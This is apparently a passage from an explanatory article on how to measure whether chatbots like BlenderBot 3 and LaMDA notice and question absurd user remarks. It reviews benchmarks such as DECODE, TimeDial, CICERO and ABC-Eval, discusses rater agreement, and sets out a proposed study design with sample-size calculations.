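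Nobody measured whether BlenderBot 3x questioned absurd remarks more often. If raters preferred warm condolences for the cat to a question about the fish, the training could have made it question such remarks less often.

A method that works on a large model may fail on a small one. Wei and colleagues trained five sizes of LaMDA-PT on about 40 tasks phrased as instructions and tested them on other kinds of task, including commonsense quizzes. The 68B and 137B versions improved, but the 8B and smaller versions got worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the training tasks may have used up the small models' capacity. A developer who trained BB3-3B to object to absurd remarks would therefore need to check that it hadn't become worse at other tasks.

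## How can common sense in conversation be measured systematically?

The remarks that Richardson and Heck typed into BlenderBot 3 and LaMDA show what might cause a chatbot to fail at common sense. To measure how often a chatbot fails, researchers must write many such remarks, decide in advance what counts as a failure, and see how people respond to the same remarks.

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers built several tests of common sense in dialogue that come closer to this. In some, a model answers questions about other people's conversations, and in others, raters judge the chatbot's own messages. A study of whether a chatbot objects when a user writes something absurd could borrow a good deal from the tests described below, although they were not designed to measure that.

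### Contradictions between messages

*I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) introduced DECODE, a test in which a program decides whether the last message of a conversation contradicts something the same speaker said earlier. In one item, a chatbot says it is a stay-at-home mom. When the user asks how many kids it has, it replies that it doesn't have any yet. Neither message mentions that stay-at-home moms have children, so the program needs common sense to detect the contradiction.

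Nie and colleagues gave crowdworkers the start of an existing conversation and asked them to continue it so that the last message contradicted an earlier one. This produced 17,713 examples. For tuning and testing, they used only the 4,121 that three other people had confirmed, and added an equal number of conversations without contradictions, so guessing would be right half the time. They also collected 764 conversations between people and chatbots, half of which end with the chatbot contradicting itself.

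They then trained RoBERTa, a 2019 model for classifying text, in two ways. One version took in the whole conversation at once. The other compared the last message $u_n$ with each earlier message $u_i$ by the same speaker, and kept the highest probability of a contradiction:

$$\hat{y} = \max_i f(u_i, u_n).$$

If $\hat{y}$ was above 0.5, the program reported a contradiction. The table shows how often each version was right.

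| Test conversations | Whole conversation at once | One earlier message at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 96.9% | 93.2% |
| Between people and chatbots | 70.0% | 84.7% |
| Written by people, contradicted messages removed | 34.4% | 78.4% |

For the last row, Nie and colleagues deleted the earlier messages that the final one contradicted, so no contradiction remained. The version that read the whole conversation at once still reported one about two thirds of the time. It had evidently learned to recognize how crowdworkers write when they are trying to contradict something. Without this check, its score of 96.9% would have looked like the better result.

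Contradictions are also harder to detect in real conversations than in a test where half the items are faulty. In the full set of conversations with chatbots, 381 of 8,933 chatbot messages (4.3%) were contradictions. The better detector found 74% of them, but only 24% of the messages it flagged were contradictions, which means about 280 correct detections and 900 false alarms. A chatbot that used such a detector to decide when to question its user would soon annoy people, because it would be wrong about three times out of four.

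The written examples consist of people contradicting themselves, so the same detector could in principle check the user's side of a conversation. It might have caught the user who said they had been married for five years but had met their wife last year. BlenderBot 3 would still have needed a way to determine whether to mention the contradiction.

Nie and colleagues also tested the 2.7B version of the first BlenderBot with different decoding rules, which determine how the model picks words. Human judges found contradictions in 38.3% of its replies with beam search, 31.8% when it drew each token from the 40 most probable, and 29.0% when it drew 20 replies that way and kept the most probable. These rates are high because half the conversations had been chosen for containing a contradiction, but the comparison is fair, and the model's parameters were the same each time. A test's result therefore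 depends on the decoding rule as well as the model, and can't be interpreted as a measure of the model alone if the rule is unstated.

Finally, they used the detector to choose among the 40-token model's candidate replies. The rate of contradictions it detected fell from 29.0% to 1.1%, but human judges still found contradictions in 25.6% of replies. The detector is therefore an unreliable measure of contradictions in replies it helped choose.

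### Questions about a conversation

*TIMEDIAL* (Qin, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) tested common sense about time. It used 1,104 conversations from DailyDialog, a collection from websites for learners of English, with one expression of time blanked out in each. The model gets four options, two of which are right. In one conversation, a speaker likes to walk to the office, and the other asks how long it takes. The right options are 15 and 20 minutes, and the wrong ones are 10 seconds and 20 hours.

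A model scores a point only if it ranks both right options above both wrong ones, which would happen by chance one time in six. People scored 97.8%. The best model, a version of Google's T5 with extra training on DailyDialog, scored 74.8%, compared with 39.1% without that training.

About half of the wrong options in TimeDial reuse a number from the conversation, to catch models that only match words. In one item, a meeting starts at three o'clock, and a speaker asks the time and leaves to avoid being late. The time could be half past one but not half past three. Three different kinds of model ranked a wrong time first. BB3-175B made a similar mistake when it asked how tomorrow's show had gone. A test like TimeDial could show whether a model generally has trouble with the order of events or made an isolated mistake.

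*CICERO* (Ghosal, Shen and colleagues, 2022) covered a wider range of inferences. Annotators took a message from an ordinary conversation and wrote down its likely cause, what would happen next, what must already have been true, the speaker's motive, or the listener's emotional reaction. They wrote about 53,000 inferences, roughly 80% of which go beyond anything the speakers mention. For example, after a customer asks for five California oranges, the seller will presumably pack them.

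In the quiz version, each question has five options. A program wrote alternative answers, and Ghosal and colleagues kept the four that best fooled a classifier. On questions with a single right answer, T5 chose it 95.5% of the time. They then trained and tested T5 on the full set, in which 14% of questions have several right answers and the model must select every right answer and no others. T5 scored 92.7% on the questions with one right answer and 3.4% on those with several. Five options allow 31 possible selections, so picking one at random would score 3.2%. The model had probably learned that questions nearly always have one right answer. The 95.5% score depended on there being only one right answer, a limit that conversations don't have.

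CICERO's annotators could choose confusion or surprise as a listener's reaction, so one of its questions could be how a listener would react to news that a fish had eaten a cat. But like other quiz questions, it would prompt the model to think about this.

All of these scores are for models from 2022 or earlier. Far more capable models have appeared since, so the measured gaps between models and people are out of date, but the lessons about test design still apply.

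### Rating whole replies

Zhou, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Commonsense-Focused Dialogues for Response Generation*, objected that nobody in real life gives a speaker a list of options, so they had models write their own replies and asked people to rate the replies. One of their examples of a commonsense reply is to reassure someone about to perform in front of a thousand people, because the person is probably nervous. BB3-175B made the same inference about the musician.

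Researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-2, a model from 2019, on several sets of conversations, including 25,000 new ones about everyday events. Three crowdworkers then rated each reply from 1 to 10 for common sense and were told not to pay much attention to grammar. Replies written by people averaged 9.3. GPT-2's replies averaged 6.9 when it was trained on the best data, and between 4.6 and 5.0 when it was trained on any one existing dataset alone. The model's ratings also varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.9 compared with 1.6 for people. Some of its replies were excellent and others very poor, so the average of 6.9 doesn't describe a typical reply very well.

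Human ratings are slow and expensive, so Zhou and colleagues trained a small network to predict them. It used the length of the reply, the probabilities DialoGPT gave it, and the number of facts in ConceptNet that link words in the reply to words in the conversation. The correlation between its scores and the human ratings was 0.21, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Squaring this suggests the network accounted for only about 4% of the variation in how people ranked the replies. Counting links, like searching ConceptNet for shared words, ignores who did what to whom.

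### Labelling faults one reply at a time

A developer also can't tell from a single rating what went wrong. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* introduced ABC-Eval, in which raters answer yes-or-no questions about each of the chatbot's replies in a conversation. One question is whether the reply misunderstands or contradicts common knowledge. Separate questions cover whether it states false facts, contradicts the chatbot's earlier messages, contradicts the user's, or ignores what the user just said.

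For this study, 46 students held 400 conversations with four chatbots, each with about 15 chatbot replies. One chatbot was BlenderBot 2 without its web search, which was too slow for the experiment. Another was the first BlenderBot, with a DECODE detector used to select its replies. The other two were Emora, the highest scorer in an Amazon competition for chatbots, and BART-FiD-RAG, which looks up text before replying. Raters first practised on three conversations with model answers, and could start work only if they made fewer than three mistakes on the last one.

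The commonsense faults appeared in 15–20% of replies, or two or three times per conversation, while about 10% of replies ignored the user. BlenderBot 2 gave false encyclopaedic facts in less than 1% of its replies, so a low rate of factual errors does not show that a chatbot has common sense. Commonsense faults were also among the best predictors of how the students rated a conversation, while the use of facts was a poor predictor.

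A reply that offers condolences for the cat might count as misunderstanding common knowledge, so ABC-Eval could detect some failures to object. But the students were cooperative and could talk about whatever they liked, so they probably rarely said anything the chatbots should have objected to.

How far we can trust the 15–20% figure depends partly on how often raters agree. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (Finch, Paek and Choi, 2023) compares the labels for 1,634 replies that two raters had each judged. On common sense, the raters gave the same answer 81.9% of the time. Most replies have no fault, and raters are bound to agree on many of those, so the rate can be high even if they often disagree about which replies are faulty. For the faults alone, the paper reports an F1 score of 55.6. We can use these two figures to calculate how the labels overlapped.

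| Number of raters who saw a commonsense fault | Replies |
|---|---|
| Both | 185 |
| One | 296 |
| Neither | 1,153 |

Of the 481 replies that at least one rater marked as faulty, both marked only 38%. Each rater marked about a fifth of all replies on average. If they had picked that fifth at random, they would have agreed 67.5% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

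$$\kappa = \frac{0.819 - 0.675}{1 - 0.675} \approx 0.44.$$

This is moderate agreement among trained raters who had written definitions. The overall rate of faults may still be about right, because disagreements partly cancel out. But a verdict on any one reply is much less certain, so we should be cautious about judgements like the one on LaMDA's reply to the painting dog.

Finch and colleagues also asked the 2023 version of ChatGPT to label the same replies. Its F1 score for commonsense faults was 34.9, and it agreed with the human labels 78.0% of the time, slightly less than the 79.6% that a program would achieve by never finding a fault. ChatGPT cost about 2 cents per conversation, while the human raters received 92 cents for this label. Newer models may well be better raters, but they would still need checking against human labels.

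### False premises and clarifying questions

To measure whether a chatbot objects to a faulty message, the tester has to send it one. One way is to ask a question with a false premise. For example, a user asked LaMDA when Yuri Gagarin landed on the moon. The chatbot passes if it replies that he never did and fails if it gives a date.

False-premise questions are relatively easy to score, but they also make it easier for a chatbot to object, because any honest answer has to address the premise. A statement like "My fish ate my cat" doesn't require an answer, so the chatbot can express sympathy and ignore the problem. A good score on false-premise questions therefore can't show that a model would question a false statement in a chat.

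A test of clarification uses messages that are ambiguous or make no sense, like the sentence about lace. The right response is to ask what the user means. The test also needs clear messages that the program should not question, because otherwise a program that always replies "What do you mean?" would get full marks.

When a chatbot doesn't object, the tester still has to find out whether it would recognise the problem if asked. ChatGPT's mistakes as a rater show that a chatbot may miss a problem even when asked directly. In one conversation, a user says that they have no trip planned, and the chatbot wishes them a wonderful trip. Asked whether this reply goes against common sense, ChatGPT judged it polite and friendly. When Finch and colleagues sorted ChatGPT's errors across nine kinds of fault, the largest group (23%) showed a lack of wisdom about human experiences.

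Suppose one hypothetical model recognises 90 of 100 absurd statements when asked about them, but questions only 25 in conversation. Another recognises 30 and also questions 25. The two would look equally gullible in a chat. The first model's developer should work on when it speaks up, since it lets 65 absurdities pass that it can recognise. The second model fails to recognise most of them, so training it to speak up would mostly produce more false alarms.

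The direct question also needs a control. A model might label every statement impossible, so the tester should ask the same question about sensible ones.

### A design for BlenderBot 3 and LaMDA

The 2023 probes could have become a proper study with fairly modest changes. The study would start with pairs of messages, one sensible and one absurd, that differ as little as possible. The messages about the cat and the fish are already such a pair. The other pairs in this table are adapted from the 2023 conversations or invented.

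| Sensible version | Absurd version | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| "My cat ate my fish." | "My fish ate my cat." | Word order |
| "I ran 5 miles yesterday." | "I ran 1,000 miles yesterday." | A number |
| "We've been married for five years. We met in college." | "We've been married for five years. We met last year." | When they met |
| "The bakery sold me some bread." | "The bakery sold me some petrol." | A noun |

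The main score would be the difference between two rates:

$$D = P(\text{questions it} \mid \text{absurd}) - P(\text{questions it} \mid \text{sensible}).$$

A chatbot that questions either everything or nothing gets $D = 0$. If BlenderBot 3 responded badly to both versions of a message, the low score would also show that the absurdity did not cause the bad responses.

For quantities, the study could use a range of values instead of one extreme. The user might say they ran 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5, 10, 26, 50, 100, 300 or 1,000 miles. People would presumably question both ends of the range and accept the middle, with more disagreement around 50 and 100, since some people do run that far in a day. A model that only sounds more impressed as the number grows would not show this pattern. The researchers also wouldn't have to decide where absurdity begins, because they could determine that from the human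 replies.

Both systems should speak as ordinary conversation partners, without a persona such as a tennis ball. Telling them to chat about anything also affects the results, because it tends to produce small talk. Skantze and Doğruöz argue that the activity people think they are engaged in limits what they take a remark to imply. The same remark can be a joke between friends and worrying at a doctor's surgery. The study should therefore specify a setting, such as two colleagues catching up after a weekend, and describe it to the models and to people in the same words.

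The researchers would have to fix and publish the decoding rule, and start every conversation with an empty memory. They should switch off web search and the safety filter for the main test. They should also test BlenderBot 3's repetition penalties in a small separate experiment. If BB3-3B questioned more absurd remarks when the penalties no longer discouraged it from repeating the user's words, part of the problem would lie in the program around the model.

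Each person in the comparison group should get only one absurd message, in the middle of an otherwise normal conversation. If half the messages are absurd, people will soon realise they are being tested and start objecting to everything. Replies to the single absurd messages would give the rate at which people really object, which may be well below 100%.

Raters would then see all the replies in random order, without knowing who or what wrote each one. Finch, Finch and Choi (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, had four groups judge the same chatbots: students who had talked to them, other students, crowdworkers and chatbot developers. The developers saw larger differences between the chatbots than the other groups did. The other students and the crowdworkers, neither of whom had taken part in the conversations, had the closest results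 on consistency. This tentatively favours outside raters who don't build chatbots, but the study had only three developers.

Raters should score noticing, asking and playing along separately. The replies below are invented.

| Reply to "My fish ate my cat." | Notices | Asks about it | Plays along |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait, how does a fish eat a cat?" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Fish don't eat cats." | Yes | No | No |
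| "That must be some fish!" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Did it at least leave the collar?" | Unclear | No | Yes |
| "I'm so sorry. What was your cat's name?" | No | No | No |

The last reply contains a question, but not about the odd part, so it doesn't count as asking. For $D$, a reply would count as questioning the message if it asks about the odd part or disputes it. "Unclear" has to be an option because a good joke often doesn't show whether the speaker noticed the odd part. To find out, the tester can open a fresh copy of the conversation and ask directly whether the event could have happened.

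Asking raters one question at a time would also make them more reliable. In an early trial of ABC-Eval, graduate raters handled four to nine labels at once, and their agreement was 0.39 on a scale similar to kappa. When the researchers split the work into smaller tasks, agreement rose to 0.50. The two trials used different conversations, so the smaller tasks may not explain all of the improvement.

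### How many conversations it would take

If a chatbot questions absurd remarks at a true rate of $p$, the chance that it misses $n$ randomly chosen ones in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with $n$ straight failures, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For three failures, this is $1 - \sqrt[3]{0.05} \approx 0.63$. A chatbot that fails three times out of three might still question most absurd remarks. The limit falls to 26% after 10 failures in a row, 10% after 30, and 5% after 59. These limits assume that somebody drew the remarks at random from a larger set. The formula doesn't apply to remarks that a researcher picked by hand or to conversations selected for publication.

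Comparing two groups takes more. Suppose people question 70% of the absurd remarks and a chatbot questions 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each group needs

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

conversations, where $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two rates. With $p_1 = 0.5$ and $p_2 = 0.7$, this gives about 93. The table shows how quickly the number rises as the difference shrinks.

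| Rates to tell apart | Independent replies needed per group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 30% | 36 |
| 50% and 70% | 93 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 |
| 15% and 20% | 906 |

The last row helps explain a result from ABC-Eval. Its developers compared four chatbots using 32 conversations, or about 480 replies, from each. With the commonsense label, they found a significant difference in only two of the six pairs. We should expect about that many if the true rates lay between 15% and 20%. The other four pairs may also have differed, by amounts the sample was too small to detect.

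The formula requires independent replies. Sending one message to BB3-3B a hundred times would add no information, because with web search off its reply should never change. With random decoding, repeats help a little. If each message gets five replies, and the correlation between replies to the same message is 0.4, the number of replies needed grows by a factor of $1 + 4 \times 0.4 = 2.6$, from 93 to about 242. Writing more messages is therefore a better use of effort than drawing more replies to each one.

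Mistakes by raters further raise the number of conversations needed. If raters recognise 80% of the replies that question the remark and wrongly credit 10% of those that don't, true rates of 50% and 70% will appear as 45% and 59%. Each group then needs 199 conversations instead of 93. The disagreement over ABC-Eval's commonsense label suggests that it is necessary to allow for such mistakes.

A study with 199 pairs of messages and three groups (BB3-3B, BB3-30B and people) would produce 1,194 replies. If two raters answered three questions about each reply, they would produce 7,164 labels. ABC-Eval's commonsense label cost about 6 cents per reply. At that rate, the rating would cost around $440, plus the cost of recruiting people to write the human replies, so money was hardly the obstacle to such a study in 2023.

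### What researchers could still run

Most of the BlenderBot 3 half of the test can still be done with BB3-3B and BB3-30B, which anyone can download. Including the first BlenderBot would also show which model produced the replies about running and lace. BB3-175B is harder to obtain and run, but leaving it out would weaken the test, because that version made the mistake about the show.

Outsiders cannot make the same measurement for LaMDA without its parameters, which Google never released. They could label the published conversations using ABC-Eval's questions, but Google chose which conversations to publish, so the results would not show how often LaMDA makes common-sense errors overall.

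The human comparison can be done without BlenderBot 3 or LaMDA. It would show how often people question a fish that eats a cat or a run of 0.01 miles, and so how unusual the chatbots' behaviour in 2023 was. Researchers could then send the same messages to current chatbots, but the study would need new, unpublished examples, because Richardson and Heck's have been public since 2023 and may be in the training data of newer models.
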